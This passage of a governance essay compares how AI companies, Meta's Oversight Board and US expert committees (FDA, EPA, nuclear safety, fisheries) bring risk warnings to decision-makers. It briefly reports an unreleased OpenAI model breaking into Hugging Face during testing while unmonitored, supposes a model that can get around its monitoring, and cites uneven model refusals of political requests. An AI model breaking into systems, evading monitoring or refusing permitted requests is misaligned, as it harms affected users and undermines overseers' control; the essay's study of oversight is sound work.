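| Management decides | The chief executive or a delegate | Why the risks are acceptable, if the model goes ahead |
| Board oversight | The board, which can reverse the decision | None specified |

### When the first report is missing

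These steps depend on somebody recognising early that a model is dangerous. In July 2026, during testing, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model, because it had underestimated what the model could do. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Fortune that the model appeared to meet the framework's "Critical" threshold, at which OpenAI is supposed to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. If Calvin is right, the model reached the company's most serious threshold before the advisory process had identified the danger.

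OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023. It doesn't appear to have published a replacement. It was still applying the existing framework on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

Who prepares the evidence is also in doubt. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company disputes this and says the team remains. If the team were disbanded, the Safety Advisory Group could still formally exist but have much less evidence to review.

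In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* said safety determinations "may be reviewed" with the group. That may just be loose wording in a blog post, but the 2025 framework states that the group reviews every deployment within its scope.

### A finding at Anthropic

Anthropic's rules used to mainly require executives to inform the board, not to get its agreement. Under the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in force until February 2026, staff wrote separate reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive in charge of carrying out the policy, made the decision and had to share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before the model was released. Neither body had to agree, but both would learn of any problem in time to object.

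Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February and introduced Risk Reports, in which the company gives its reasons for continuing to develop and deploy its models. Anthropic publishes these reports with redactions. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, explains that the board and the trust must approve a Risk Report if the decision to go ahead rests partly on "marginal risk". This is the argument that a model adds little danger because competitors' models already pose the same threat. Requiring a second opinion here is sensible because any company in a race can make that argument.

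The trust has no general power over releases, but it has an approval right in one situation. That right comes from a company policy, which is easier to change than a charter. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, counts these approvals among the commitments that matter most. But he stresses how much flexibility Anthropic has kept, and concludes that the policy relies on trusting the company.

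Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to check what management tells it. Anthropic gave the trustees regular briefings, the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and the power to approve the company's choice of reviewers, so managers can't simply pick a friendly one. None of these lets the trust stop a release if the review goes badly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, keeps both the Risk Reports and the outside reviews.

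Risk Reports should make it easier to see why Anthropic went ahead with a model. They are less likely to reveal a refusal, because Anthropic might never publish a report that the trust had declined to approve.

### Twelve frameworks scored

In December 2025 the nonprofit SaferAI published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues), which compares the frameworks of twelve AI developers on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each company received a score on each criterion, on a scale from 0 percent for no mention to 100 percent for an exemplary commitment. Firm promises earned more than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher did the initial scoring for governance, another scored everything else, and two more reviewed all the results.

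Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. The median for governance was 20 percent, but a company that copied the best practices among the twelve companies would have scored 75 percent. That gap was wider than for any other part of the frameworks, which is somewhat encouraging because companies can copy a reporting rule without any new science.

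| Company | Governance overall | Risk committee of the board | Oversight outside the board | Reports to managers and board | Internal audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 25% | 75% | 75% | 25% |
| G42 | 38% | 10% or less | 0% | 50% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 90% | 0% | 75% | 0% |
| Naver | 18% | 90% | 0% | 10% | 0% |

The study found board-level risk committees at "only three" companies: OpenAI, the South Korean internet company Naver, and Anthropic. The real number was closer to two, because the researchers noted that Anthropic had no designated risk committee. Anthropic got 25 percent because its board received the reports and approved changes to the policy. Naver's board or risk committee makes the final decision on a dangerous model, but the framework contains almost nothing on how findings reach the directors.

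Only Anthropic scored well for oversight outside the board, because of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Google DeepMind got 10 percent for referring to "appropriate corporate governance bodies", but an outsider can't tell from that phrase who could reject a recommendation. The other ten companies got zero.

Elsewhere, the power to refuse usually sits with executives. Microsoft delegates it to designated senior executives. Amazon sends any result above its critical threshold to the company's chief security officer, its lawyers and the senior vice president whose team built the model. That senior vice president has an interest in the outcome. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, has a "Frontier AI Governance Board", but its four members are executives rather than directors.

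These scores measure what companies have written down. A company with careful directors and a vague framework would do badly, while one that ignored a detailed framework would do well. SaferAI disclosed that it helped write G42's framework, which came third overall. The basic finding about committees doesn't depend much on fine judgements, though, since nine of the twelve companies scored 10 percent or less.

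Some of the results are now out of date. Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's 2025 policy, so they gave no credit for the trust's newer powers. Anthropic's board also now has a safety and risk committee. OpenAI's committee, now part of the nonprofit, could reasonably count as oversight outside the company's board. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating the developer's own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. A written promise to inform the board may therefore have some legal force.

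### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", the administration's new name for AI. The companies agreed to four layers of control. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the wording. Each company will:

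- monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, including whether they hack into other systems;
- empower an internal team to check that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the controls as well;
- designate an independent committee of the board to receive reports from all of these people and "ensure any issues identified are remediated".

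The last item would be a real change for several signers. Nine months earlier, Google DeepMind, Meta, Nvidia and xAI had each scored 10 percent or less for a board risk committee.

Taken literally, the accord requires the committee to see that problems get fixed, not just to inform the board of them. But it has no procedure for a disagreement. If an auditor reports that a safeguard is too weak and the directors think it is good enough, they can decide that there is no "issue" to remedy, without giving the auditor reasons or telling anyone outside.

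The accord is also voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but the National Law Review notes that it carries no penalties and no agency supervises it. It doesn't set qualifications for auditors or define their independence, and companies needn't publish the results. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the government appoints no common auditor and that there is no single method of testing. A company can therefore hire and pay its own auditor, agree with it on what to test, and keep the report private. All twelve companies in the SaferAI study scored zero on whether they promise not to interfere with what outside evaluators write, and the accord doesn't address this.

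The signers agreed that, over time, it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the president described the approach as "self-policing" and then set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days.

### Dates without a finished audit

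The accord had no deadlines until the task force met the companies in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists what they agreed; SpaceX has now taken xAI's place. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

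The audit itself has no deadline, so a company could meet every deadline without any director reading an outside auditor's finding. An auditor hired on 31 December would have a month before the directors met, and the standards for judging the company might not exist until the end of that month. The committee will therefore probably hear about plans and appointments at its first meetings.

The December dates also don't cover how soon an auditor must tell the committee about an urgent problem, or how soon the committee must reply. Suppose an auditor finds in March that a model can get around its monitoring, and the company plans to release the model in April. If the committee next meets in May, the directors will learn of the problem after the release without anyone having broken the accord.

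### Can directors be liable for ignoring an auditor?

Scott Kupor, one of the task force's vice chairs, has argued that directors who ignore an auditor's finding risk personal liability. If he is right, stockholders' lawsuits would give the accord some legal force. Delaware law is the natural test of his argument, although SpaceX moved its incorporation to Texas in 2024.

Under *Caremark*, a 1996 decision of Delaware's Court of Chancery, directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings important risks to the board. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court said directors breach this duty if they fail to set up any such system, or if they have one and consciously fail to monitor it. Either is a breach of loyalty, so a charter clause that protects directors from paying damages for carelessness doesn't cover it. Liability is hard to establish, however, because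 the original test, quoted in Mondaq's law-firm article *Does AI Care About Caremark?*, requires a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight.

Two cases from 2019 support Kupor. In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, stockholders sued the directors of the ice-cream maker Blue Bell after a listeria outbreak killed three people. They alleged that the board had no committee for food safety and no regular way of hearing about it, even though managers had received worrying reports. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed. In *Clovis*, the Court of Chancery declined to dismiss a claim that a drug company's directors had ignored signs that managers were misreporting clinical trial results. Directors of an AI company who left an auditor's warnings unread would seem to be in a similar position.

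But both companies worked under strict safety laws, and courts are much less willing to punish directors for misjudging a business risk. In *Citigroup* (2009), the Court of Chancery dismissed claims that directors had missed warnings about the bank's exposure to risky mortgages. If an auditor found that an AI model's safeguards were too weak, courts might treat that as a business risk too, since the accord isn't law. Directors would be at greater legal risk if the auditor found that the company had broken its own published framework, because California can fine the company for that.

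Kupor's claim also depends on the word "ignore". Directors who read a finding, question the auditor and reject the advice in good faith have not ignored it, even if they turn out to be wrong. Courts generally defer to such decisions. The threat of liability should therefore encourage directors to discuss a warning and record their decision, but it doesn't oblige them to delay the release.

Personal liability, where directors pay with their own money, is even rarer. Stockholders who sued Boeing's directors over the crashes of two 737 MAX aircraft settled in 2021 for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid.

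The accord may even make directors safer from stockholder suits. A board with an independent committee, an outside auditor and minutes of a January meeting can easily show that it had a reporting system, which defeats the claim that it had none. Stockholders would then have to prove that the directors knew of a particular warning and deliberately did nothing. That would require evidence that the warning reached the board, but the accord lets each company decide how much of an auditor's report the directors see.

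## Outside panels that a company agrees to obey or to answer

Under most of the reporting rules at AI companies, directors may still reject a warning after reading it. Meta has given up that freedom on individual posts, where it has promised to obey the Oversight Board. The board, which Meta launched in 2019, is a group of about twenty outside experts who review Meta's decisions to remove posts from Facebook, Instagram or Threads, or to leave them up. On policy, Meta has promised only to answer the board. Despite the board's name, Meta's directors still govern the company.

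### Orders about posts, advice about policy

A user who has lost an appeal within Meta can ask the Oversight Board to take the case, and Meta can refer cases too. The board chooses which cases to hear, and five of its members decide each standard case. Its current charter (2023) requires Meta to carry out the decision promptly, and its latest bylaws (2025) set a deadline of seven days.

The members can also recommend changes to Meta's rules or to how it enforces them, and Meta can ask them for a "policy advisory opinion" on a broader question. Neither the recommendations nor the opinions bind Meta, but it must respond to them publicly within 60 days. The limit was 30 days in the first bylaws, published when Meta was still called Facebook (Facebook 2020). No rule attaches a consequence to silence, so a recommendation that Meta ignores stays unanswered.

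If the Oversight Board decides that Meta wrongly removed a photograph of a protest, Meta must restore it within a week. If the Board also recommends better training for moderators, Meta can decline as long as it says so publicly within 60 days.

The Oversight Board's power to bind Meta has several limits. Meta needn't carry out a decision if doing so "could violate the law", and its own lawyers check for this before it restores a post. The Board can't review private messages, Marketplace listings, anything on WhatsApp or disputes over intellectual property. Meta has to act on identical copies of a post in a similar context only if it decides it has the technical and operational capacity. It can also refuse to hand over information it thinks the Board doesn't reasonably need.

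Meta's promise to obey the Oversight Board is harder to change than its 60-day deadline for answering. The promise is in the charter, which can change only if Meta, a majority of the Oversight Board and a majority of the individual trustees who oversee the board's funding agree. The deadline is in a part of the bylaws that Meta can amend after consulting the board, if the trustees consent. Two thirds of the board's members would also have to agree to a change that took away one of their powers, but it is unclear whether extending the deadline would do that.

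### A trust that Meta pays for

Meta funds the Oversight Board through a trust, so it can't punish an unwelcome decision by withholding a member's pay. The trust set up a company that employs the staff, pays the members and provides their services to Meta under a contract. Meta can't take back money it has given to the trust. Members vote on candidates for vacant seats, and the trustees appoint the winners. The trustees may remove a member for breaking the code of conduct but not for a decision about a post. Meta influences membership mainly by selecting the trustees.

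The trust protects only the money it already holds. The bylaws commit Meta to at least six years of funding but don't say when the six years begin. If they began when Meta and the trustees signed the trust agreement in October 2019, they are over. Social Media Today's *Meta reaffirms funding for Oversight Board* (2026) relays a report that Meta had considered ending its funding. Instead, Meta added $13 million in May 2026 to fund the Oversight Board through 2028. CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028* puts Meta's previous commitment at at least $30 million a year for three years, so either the trust has considerable savings or the Oversight Board will have to manage on less. There is no evidence that concern about funding has affected any decision, but members who want the Oversight Board to continue after 2028 have a reason not to antagonise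 Meta too much.

### How much Meta has adopted

Two Oversight Board members, Yoshino and Lemos (2026), write in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* that the board had issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations by July 2026. By its own count, Meta had adopted roughly 75 percent of the recommendations wholly or in part.

Both sides agree that Meta has obeyed the binding decisions. Meta's *Oversight Board facts* states that it has carried out all of them. On the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino (2026) discuss the most difficult example, a speech by Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia. The Oversight Board judged that the speech incited violence against political opponents, and Meta disagreed. Yoshino worried that Hun Sen might expel Facebook or shut down the country's internet, but Meta took the speech down anyway.

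Most decisions were much less of a burden on Meta. Yoshino said many of them corrected obvious mistakes that nobody had caught, and that the recommendations had mattered more because they dealt with how such mistakes happen. If that is right, the Oversight Board has had most of its effect through its recommendations, which Meta is free to reject. Yoshino isn't neutral, but this was a change of mind. When interviewing for the job, Yoshino had kept asking whether the decisions would be binding.

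The figure of 75 percent is harder to confirm. Turner (2026), in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, writes for Meta that the company had responded to 326 recommendations by December 2025. Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations* lists the individual answers, 21 of them dated between January and 5 June 2026:

| Meta's answer | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Implementing in full | 4 |
| Implementing in part | 9 |
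| Work Meta already does | 4 |
| Assessing feasibility | 3 |
| No further action | 1 |

Meta agreed at least in part to 13 of the 21 recommendations, or 62 percent. The share rises to 81 percent if the four that Meta said it was already doing count as adopted. These are promises, and by June 2026 Meta had not marked as complete any recommendation it had answered since the beginning of August 2025.

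Meta can also meet the deadline without deciding anything. In January 2025 it began dismantling its American fact-checking programme and relaxed its rules on subjects such as gender identity. In April the Oversight Board criticised the company for acting "hastily" and recommended, among other things, that it remove the word "transgenderism" from its policy on hateful conduct. Meta answered on 20 June 2025 that it was assessing whether this was feasible, and almost a year later it was still doing so.

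The episode also exposed a larger weakness, which is that the Oversight Board can order Meta to restore a post, but Meta can rewrite the policy that applies to the next one. Not all outside opinion is favourable either, and a study excerpted in The Living Library's *The Meta Oversight Board’s First Term* calls the result a "tremendous missed opportunity".

### Should an ethics board's decisions bind?

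In 2023 Schuett and colleagues found only one ethics board, Meta's, that could make binding decisions. They used "ethics board" for any group meant to promote ethical behaviour in an organisation. They thought binding power would probably make an AI company's ethics board more effective and the company's commitment more credible. They also expected many companies to refuse to grant this power, mainly because the companies would lose some of their own.

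In the analysis by Schuett and colleagues, binding force comes from a contract between the company and a separate legal entity. It would be very difficult, if not impossible, to give the same force to a group of employees. Because damages for a breach could be small, they suggest that the contract could include penalties, which would have to be large. A company that expected to earn $500 million from a release might treat a $50 million penalty as a cost of doing business.

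They also suggest that the contract could let directors override a decision by matching the proportion of the ethics board that voted for it. Suppose an ethics board of five rejects a release and the company has fifteen directors. Nine directors could override a vote of three to two, and twelve could override a vote of four to one. Overriding a unanimous vote would take all fifteen, so a single director could block the override.

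The rule makes sense to the extent that agreement among experts is a sign that they are right. But the rule also gives them a reason to hide their doubts, since each dissenting vote makes an override easier. A company that wanted to release the model would need to win over only one of the five to cut the number of directors it needed from fifteen to twelve.

Meta's Oversight Board is no longer the only body with binding power. OpenAI has its Safety and Security Committee, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve certain Risk Reports. OpenAI's arrangement is closer to what Schuett and colleagues described, because it includes a contract between two legal entities, but the committee overlaps with the company's board, so it is hardly an outside panel.

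### Two panels that could only advise

Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, had an eleven-member ethics board for AI and policing technology. According to Schuett and colleagues, the board held two official meetings a year, with other contact in between, and published two annual reports. In 2022 Axon announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting the board first. Nine members publicly resigned, which effectively ended the board after three years. Later that year Axon announced a replacement that would give feedback on a limited number of products.

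Google's panel didn't last nearly as long. In 2019 it announced an eight-member Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which planned to meet four times a year and publish a summary of its discussions. Employees petitioned Google to remove two controversial members. Another member, Alessandro Acquisti, said on Twitter that he was resigning in protest at how Google had set up the council. Google shut it down a week after announcing it, probably before it had given any advice.

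A modest rule requiring Axon to consult its ethics board before announcing a product might have helped, because the members could have objected while the plan was still private and easier to drop. Binding power wouldn't have saved Google's council, because employees objected to who was on it.

Resignation can embarrass a company, alert its customers and encourage employees to protest. But members have the most influence while they are still deciding whether to resign, because they can ask for changes in return for staying. Even if nine resignations stop one product, those nine advisers can't review the next one. Members are also more likely to resign over something shocking, such as armed drones in schools, than over a series of small compromises on safety.

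Advisers who can publish their findings can repeatedly put pressure on a company without leaving. The Oversight Board publishes its decisions and its own assessment of how Meta responds to recommendations. In October 2026 it also published a statement by its co-chairs on Meta's handling of the "No Kings" Instagram account and of elections in Brazil and elsewhere (Oversight Board, 2026).

Publicity only works if people the company needs are paying attention. For example, Schuett and colleagues point out that employees' threats to leave matter most at a company that struggles to find talent. AI researchers are therefore in a good position to make such threats. But advisers who examine an unreleased model would probably have to sign confidentiality agreements, and some of their worst findings, such as a new way to make a weapon, might be too dangerous to publish.

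### Proposals for AI companies

In 2026 several members of the Oversight Board proposed similar bodies for AI companies. Yoshino and Lemos were responding to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had called for legislation and stronger self-governance. They want independent bodies that make binding decisions on specific questions and give non-binding advice, with the company responding publicly to both. The bodies' funding would be irrevocable, and their members would serve fixed terms and be removable only for cause. They would judge the company by standards it couldn't change whenever convenient, such as human rights law or a published constitution. Yoshino and Lemos call Anthropic's trust "genuinely innovative" but object that its governing agreement is secret and its trustees serve terms of only one year.

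Nossel, in *Claude’s Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, is more concerned with the people who use AI. Anthropic's constitution sets out the values it wants its model, Claude, to have, but Nossel objects that it gives users no rights. If Claude refuses to answer a political question, for example, Nossel thinks the user should get an explanation and be able to contest the refusal. Nossel also argues that independent oversight would help hold Anthropic to its stated values, but admits that the Oversight Board's powers are "sharply limited".

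In Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, a founding member of the Oversight Board proposes a new body that would choose its own members and have binding authority. An industry-wide fund could finance it, so that it wouldn't depend on any single company. It would also give guidance on emerging risks, because the author considers a body that only reviews cases after harm has occurred "structurally too slow for AI".

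A shared fund might avoid the Oversight Board's difficulty in recruiting companies other than Meta. Yoshino said that others had refused to join because they saw the board as under Meta's control and expected Meta to get the credit. They could also read its published decisions for free. Klonick, a law professor who followed the board's creation, had heard from other platforms that they didn't need such a body because their reputations weren't suffering as Meta's was. Yoshino expects AI companies to refuse too until they have a comparable crisis.

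These proposals all come from people inside the institution they recommend. These people know its practical problems better than most outsiders do, but they also have a motive to believe it works.

### Judging a post and judging a model

Frazier, one of the podcast's hosts, objected that ruling on an AI company's biggest decisions takes far more expertise, time and resources than ruling on a hateful post. Yoshino thought the governance principles of independence, outside standards and transparency would carry over. Those principles are a reasonable guide to setting up such a body, but its independent members could still lack the knowledge to decide whether a model is safe.

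Outside panels might also be too slow. The Oversight Board normally has up to 90 days to select a case and aims to decide it within another 90. Meta then has seven days to comply, so the process can take about six months. An expedited review can take 30 days, and Meta decides what to do with the post in the meantime. These delays are tolerable for most posts because Meta can restore them. But if an AI company could release a model while a panel was still deliberating, the panel's decision might come too late, especially if the company published the model's weights, which let anyone copy and run it. A binding decision on releases would therefore need a rule that the company must wait for it.

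Members of the Oversight Board can read a disputed post themselves, but to judge an AI model they would need to test it or rely on tests by the company or an outside auditor. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warns that without guaranteed access, an oversight body is "free to evaluate only what it is allowed to see". Outsiders can study some problems once a model is public, but that is too late to inform the decision to release it. For example, the Oversight Board found that models refused requests about repressive regimes more than twice as often as requests about more democratic ones, according to MLex's *AI systems reinforce political censorship, Meta’s Oversight Board says*.

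The Oversight Board came closest to reviewing a product launch in its advisory opinion of 26 March 2026, which considered whether Meta should expand Community Notes beyond the United States. Community Notes lets users add context to misleading posts. Just Security's *The Meta Oversight Board’s Advisory Opinion on Global Community Notes Rollout* reports the Board's warning that a uniform approach could cause harm in conflict zones and under repressive governments. The Board recommended that where Community Notes could itself endanger users, Meta should wait until it could show that it had reduced the risk. A safety panel might give much the same advice about an AI model. The Board's recommendation didn't bind Meta, which agreed to implement it in part. Meta dates its answer 5 June, 71 days after the opinion and 11 days after the deadline.

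An AI company could give outside experts binding power over a narrower question, such as whether a model has passed the tests in the company's own safety framework. This would be more like checking a post against Meta's rules, and it would have the same weakness, because the company could relax the framework before its next model. Experts who decided for themselves what risk was acceptable wouldn't depend on the framework, but they would take a core decision away from the directors, which Delaware law makes difficult to do by an ordinary contract.

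## Expert committees that advise public authorities

A legislature can pass a statute giving expert advice as much force as it likes, whereas a company that wants to be bound by its advisers has to find a legal way around its directors' duties. Advice to American federal agencies is ordinarily "advisory only", but Congress has often required agencies to do more than consider it. In fisheries, Congress has barred catch limits above the level scientists recommend.

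### Drug approvals: the regulator may disagree

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States. It can refer a difficult application to a committee of outside doctors, statisticians and other experts, who discuss the evidence in public and vote on questions the agency wrote. FDA regulations leave the commissioner "sole discretion" over what action to take. Under 21 U.S.C. § 355(n), the responsible official must review the committee's recommendations within 90 days and tell the affected parties, usually the manufacturer, what the agency has decided or why it hasn't decided yet. The official must also record the reasons for the final decision, but doesn't have to send them to the committee.

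Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019), in *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions, 2008–2015*, examined 376 meetings at which committees voted and found that the FDA's final action departed from the advice in 22 percent of cases. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making on Prescription Drugs, 2010-2021*, found that, across 409 meetings on human drugs, the agency's actions matched 262 of 298 votes, or 88 percent. The agency approved new drugs after 97 percent of favourable votes but withheld approval after only 67 percent of unfavourable ones.

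The studies' findings seem to conflict on whether the agency or its advisers are more cautious. Zhang and colleagues found that the agency was stricter in about three quarters of their disagreements, but the later figures for new drugs suggest that it more often approved what a committee opposed. The two results may be compatible, because the first study also covered other medical products and because the agency may approve a drug years after first refusing it.

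A high rate of agreement is weak evidence of the committees' influence, because the agency and its advisers look at the same trials and would often reach the same answer independently. The agency can also avoid an awkward vote by not holding a meeting. Daval and colleagues counted 50 meetings on human drugs in 2012 but 18 in each of 2020 and 2021.

The best-known recent departure from committee advice concerned aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug. In November 2020 the agency asked its advisers whether one favourable trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked, given that a second trial had failed. Ten voted no and one was uncertain. The agency approved the drug the following June on the different ground that it reduced a protein in the brain, which the agency considered reasonably likely to help patients. Three committee members resigned, including Aaron Kesselheim, who later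 co-wrote the 2023 study. The approval stood until the manufacturer discontinued the drug in 2024.

### Air pollution: an explanation that a court can read

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets national limits for common air pollutants. The Clean Air Act gives it a seven-member Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, which reviews the limits every five years and recommends changes. If the agency proposes a limit that differs in any important respect from the committee's recommendation, 42 U.S.C. § 7607(d)(3) requires it to publish its reasons. ICANN's board must also give its advisers reasons, but anyone with standing can challenge the EPA's explanation in a federal appeals court, which can send the decision back if the reasons are inadequate.

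In 2006 the agency kept its annual limit for fine soot particles at 15 micrograms per cubic metre, although most of the committee had recommended 13 or 14. In *American Farm Bureau Federation v. EPA* (2009), the court found that the agency hadn't adequately explained why 15 would protect public health, including that of children and other vulnerable people. The court left the old limit in force while the agency reconsidered. In December 2012 the agency lowered it to 12, below the range the committee had originally recommended. The duty to explain changed the outcome, but only six years after the original decision.

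The agency won a similar case over ozone. Its advisers had unanimously recommended a limit between 0.060 and 0.070 parts per million, but in 2008 it chose 0.075. In *Mississippi v. EPA* (2013), the court upheld 0.075 as the limit for protecting public health. The judges would have expected a sound scientific reason for rejecting a scientific finding, but the committee hadn't made clear how far its range rested on science and how far on a judgement about how much protection people should have. The agency was entitled to make that judgement itself. Advisers who want their advice to carry weight in court therefore have a strong reason to separate their scientific findings from their policy judgements.

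The agency's administrator appoints the committee. Administrators dismissed the entire membership in 2021 and again in 2025, under presidents of different parties. An administrator who expects unwelcome advice can therefore look for different advisers beforehand to avoid having to explain the advice away.

### Nuclear weapons sites: an answer within 45 days

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has up to five members, whom the president appoints with the Senate's consent. It examines safety at the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons sites but does not govern them. It sends recommendations to the energy secretary, who may reject them.

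42 U.S.C. § 2286d sets the timetable. The secretary has 30 days to comment on a draft before the board publishes its final recommendation. The secretary must accept or reject the recommendation, in whole or in part, and publish the answer within 45 days of its publication, though the board can allow up to 45 days more. If the secretary rejects any of it, the board has 30 days to reaffirm or revise its advice, and the secretary has another 30 to make a final decision, publish the reasons and report them to Congress.

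For a recommendation published on 1 March, the secretary's first response is due by 15 April, the board's reply by 15 May and the secretary's final decision by 14 June. If the secretary accepts the recommendation, an implementation plan is due within 90 days of the final decision, which can be extended by 45 days. The statute gives silence no legal effect, so a missed deadline embarrasses the secretary but doesn't turn the recommendation into an order.

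These deadlines are much stricter than anything ICANN's technical committees have, but they mainly make the secretary answer sooner. In May 1994 the board issued Recommendation 94-1, which urged the department to stabilise plutonium and other dangerous materials left in tanks, pipes and decaying containers when weapons production stopped, with the most urgent work done within two to three years. The department accepted the recommendation but fell well behind its own schedule, so in January 2000 the board issued Recommendation 2000-1 about the same materials. A secretary can accept advice on time and in good faith but lack the money or equipment to follow it.

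### Fisheries: a ceiling the council may not exceed

Eight regional councils draw up the rules for fishing in US federal waters. Their members include state and federal officials and governors' nominees, many of whom fish for a living or for sport. The National Marine Fisheries Service reviews the rules and puts them into effect on behalf of the commerce secretary.

Each fishery council has a scientific and statistical committee. Until Congress amended the fisheries law in 2006, a council could set a larger catch than its scientists recommended. The council for Alaska had long stayed within its scientists' figure, and Congress in effect required every council to do the same. Under 16 U.S.C. § 1852(h)(6), a council's annual catch limits "may not exceed the fishing level recommendations" of its scientific committee or of a formal peer review. The requirement for annual limits applied from 2010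 to stocks already subject to overfishing and from 2011 to most others, with exceptions for species that live only about a year and for some stocks managed under international agreements.

The council cannot vote to exceed the catch limit that the scientists recommend, however large the majority. It may set a lower limit, for instance to protect another species or to make the catch steadier from year to year. It also decides how to share the catch among boats, seasons and types of gear, which for many fishers matters as much as the total.

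A federal judge enforced the rule in *Conservation Law Foundation v. Pritzker* (2014), striking down an arrangement that let New England boats carry unused quota into the following year, because the total catch it allowed could exceed the scientists' figure.

### An example in tonnes

Scientists first estimate the *overfishing limit*, the catch above which fishing would be too fast for the stock to sustain. They then subtract an allowance for uncertainty to get the *acceptable biological catch*, which is the most the council can allow.

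Suppose the best estimate of the overfishing limit is 10,000 tonnes. The true limit could be higher or lower, so a catch of 10,000 tonnes would have about a 50 percent chance of being too much. Under federal guidelines, councils may not accept a higher risk than that. Many councils adopt a policy on how much risk to accept, and the council in this example accepts a 40 percent chance of overfishing.

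The scientists decide how uncertain the estimate is. A common method treats the possible error as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation written σ. The ceiling is then

acceptable biological catch = overfishing limit × e^(zσ)

where z is the point on a standard bell curve with 40 percent of the area below it, about −0.253. If the scientists set σ at 0.5, the ceiling is 10,000 × e^(−0.127), or about 8,810 tonnes. The council may choose 8,810 tonnes, or 8,000. It can't choose 9,000, even unanimously.

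| Scientists' uncertainty (σ) | Council accepts 30% risk | Council accepts 40% risk | Council accepts 45% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7,690 tonnes | 8,810 tonnes | 9,390 tonnes |
| 1.0 | 5,920 tonnes | 7,760 tonnes | 8,820 tonnes |

If the council wants 9,000 tonnes, it can ask the scientists to look at the evidence again or accept more risk in future. A policy of 45 percent would raise the ceiling to 9,390 tonnes even if the evidence about the fish stayed the same.

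### What followed the 2006 law

Overfishing became less common. The National Marine Fisheries Service listed 41 stocks as subject to overfishing in 2007, about 17 percent of those whose status it knew. Its report for 2023 listed 21, or 6 percent.

The ceiling probably accounts for some of the improvement, but it is hard to say how much. The same law also required measures to stop fishers exceeding their limits or to make up for it when they did. An older law already required councils to rebuild depleted stocks, and some fisheries were giving boats individual shares of the catch. The set of stocks with a known status also changed, so the two percentages don't cover exactly the same stocks. No comparable group of American councils remained free to exceed their scientists' advice.

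The rule can fail even when everyone obeys it, as happened in New England. In *Uncertainty in stock assessment estimates for New England groundfish and its impact on achieving target harvest rates*, Wiedenmann and Jensen (2018) found that scientists had often overestimated how many cod, flounder and similar fish there were, so boats could stay within their limits and still take too large a share of the stock. The council could already set limits lower than its scientists advised, so freedom to override them would only have let it set higher ones, which fishers usually pressed for.

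Scientists have little data on many species. Newman, Berkson and Suatoni (2015), in *Current methods for setting catch limits for data-limited fish stocks in the United States*, found that more than half of the catch limits they reviewed came from methods designed for stocks with limited data. Some of these methods rely mainly on past catches. The scientists' figure is just as binding on the council in these cases, even though it is much closer to an educated guess.

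A legal limit also has to control what people actually catch. In 2017 the Commerce Department extended the season for private anglers fishing for red snapper in the federal waters of the Gulf of Mexico from three days to 42. The department acknowledged in its notice that the anglers would substantially exceed their catch limit. Neither the scientists' recommendation nor the limit had changed, but the department let people fish for too long to stay within the limit.

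### Who chooses the acceptable risk?

Federal guidelines try to divide the work between the council and its scientists. The scientists assess how likely a given catch is to cause overfishing. Deciding how much of that risk to accept is largely a policy choice, because a smaller catch reduces fishers' income now, but a depleted stock reduces it more later. The council therefore chooses the acceptable risk with the scientists' advice, and the scientists apply it to each stock using a formula. They may depart from the formula if they explain why.

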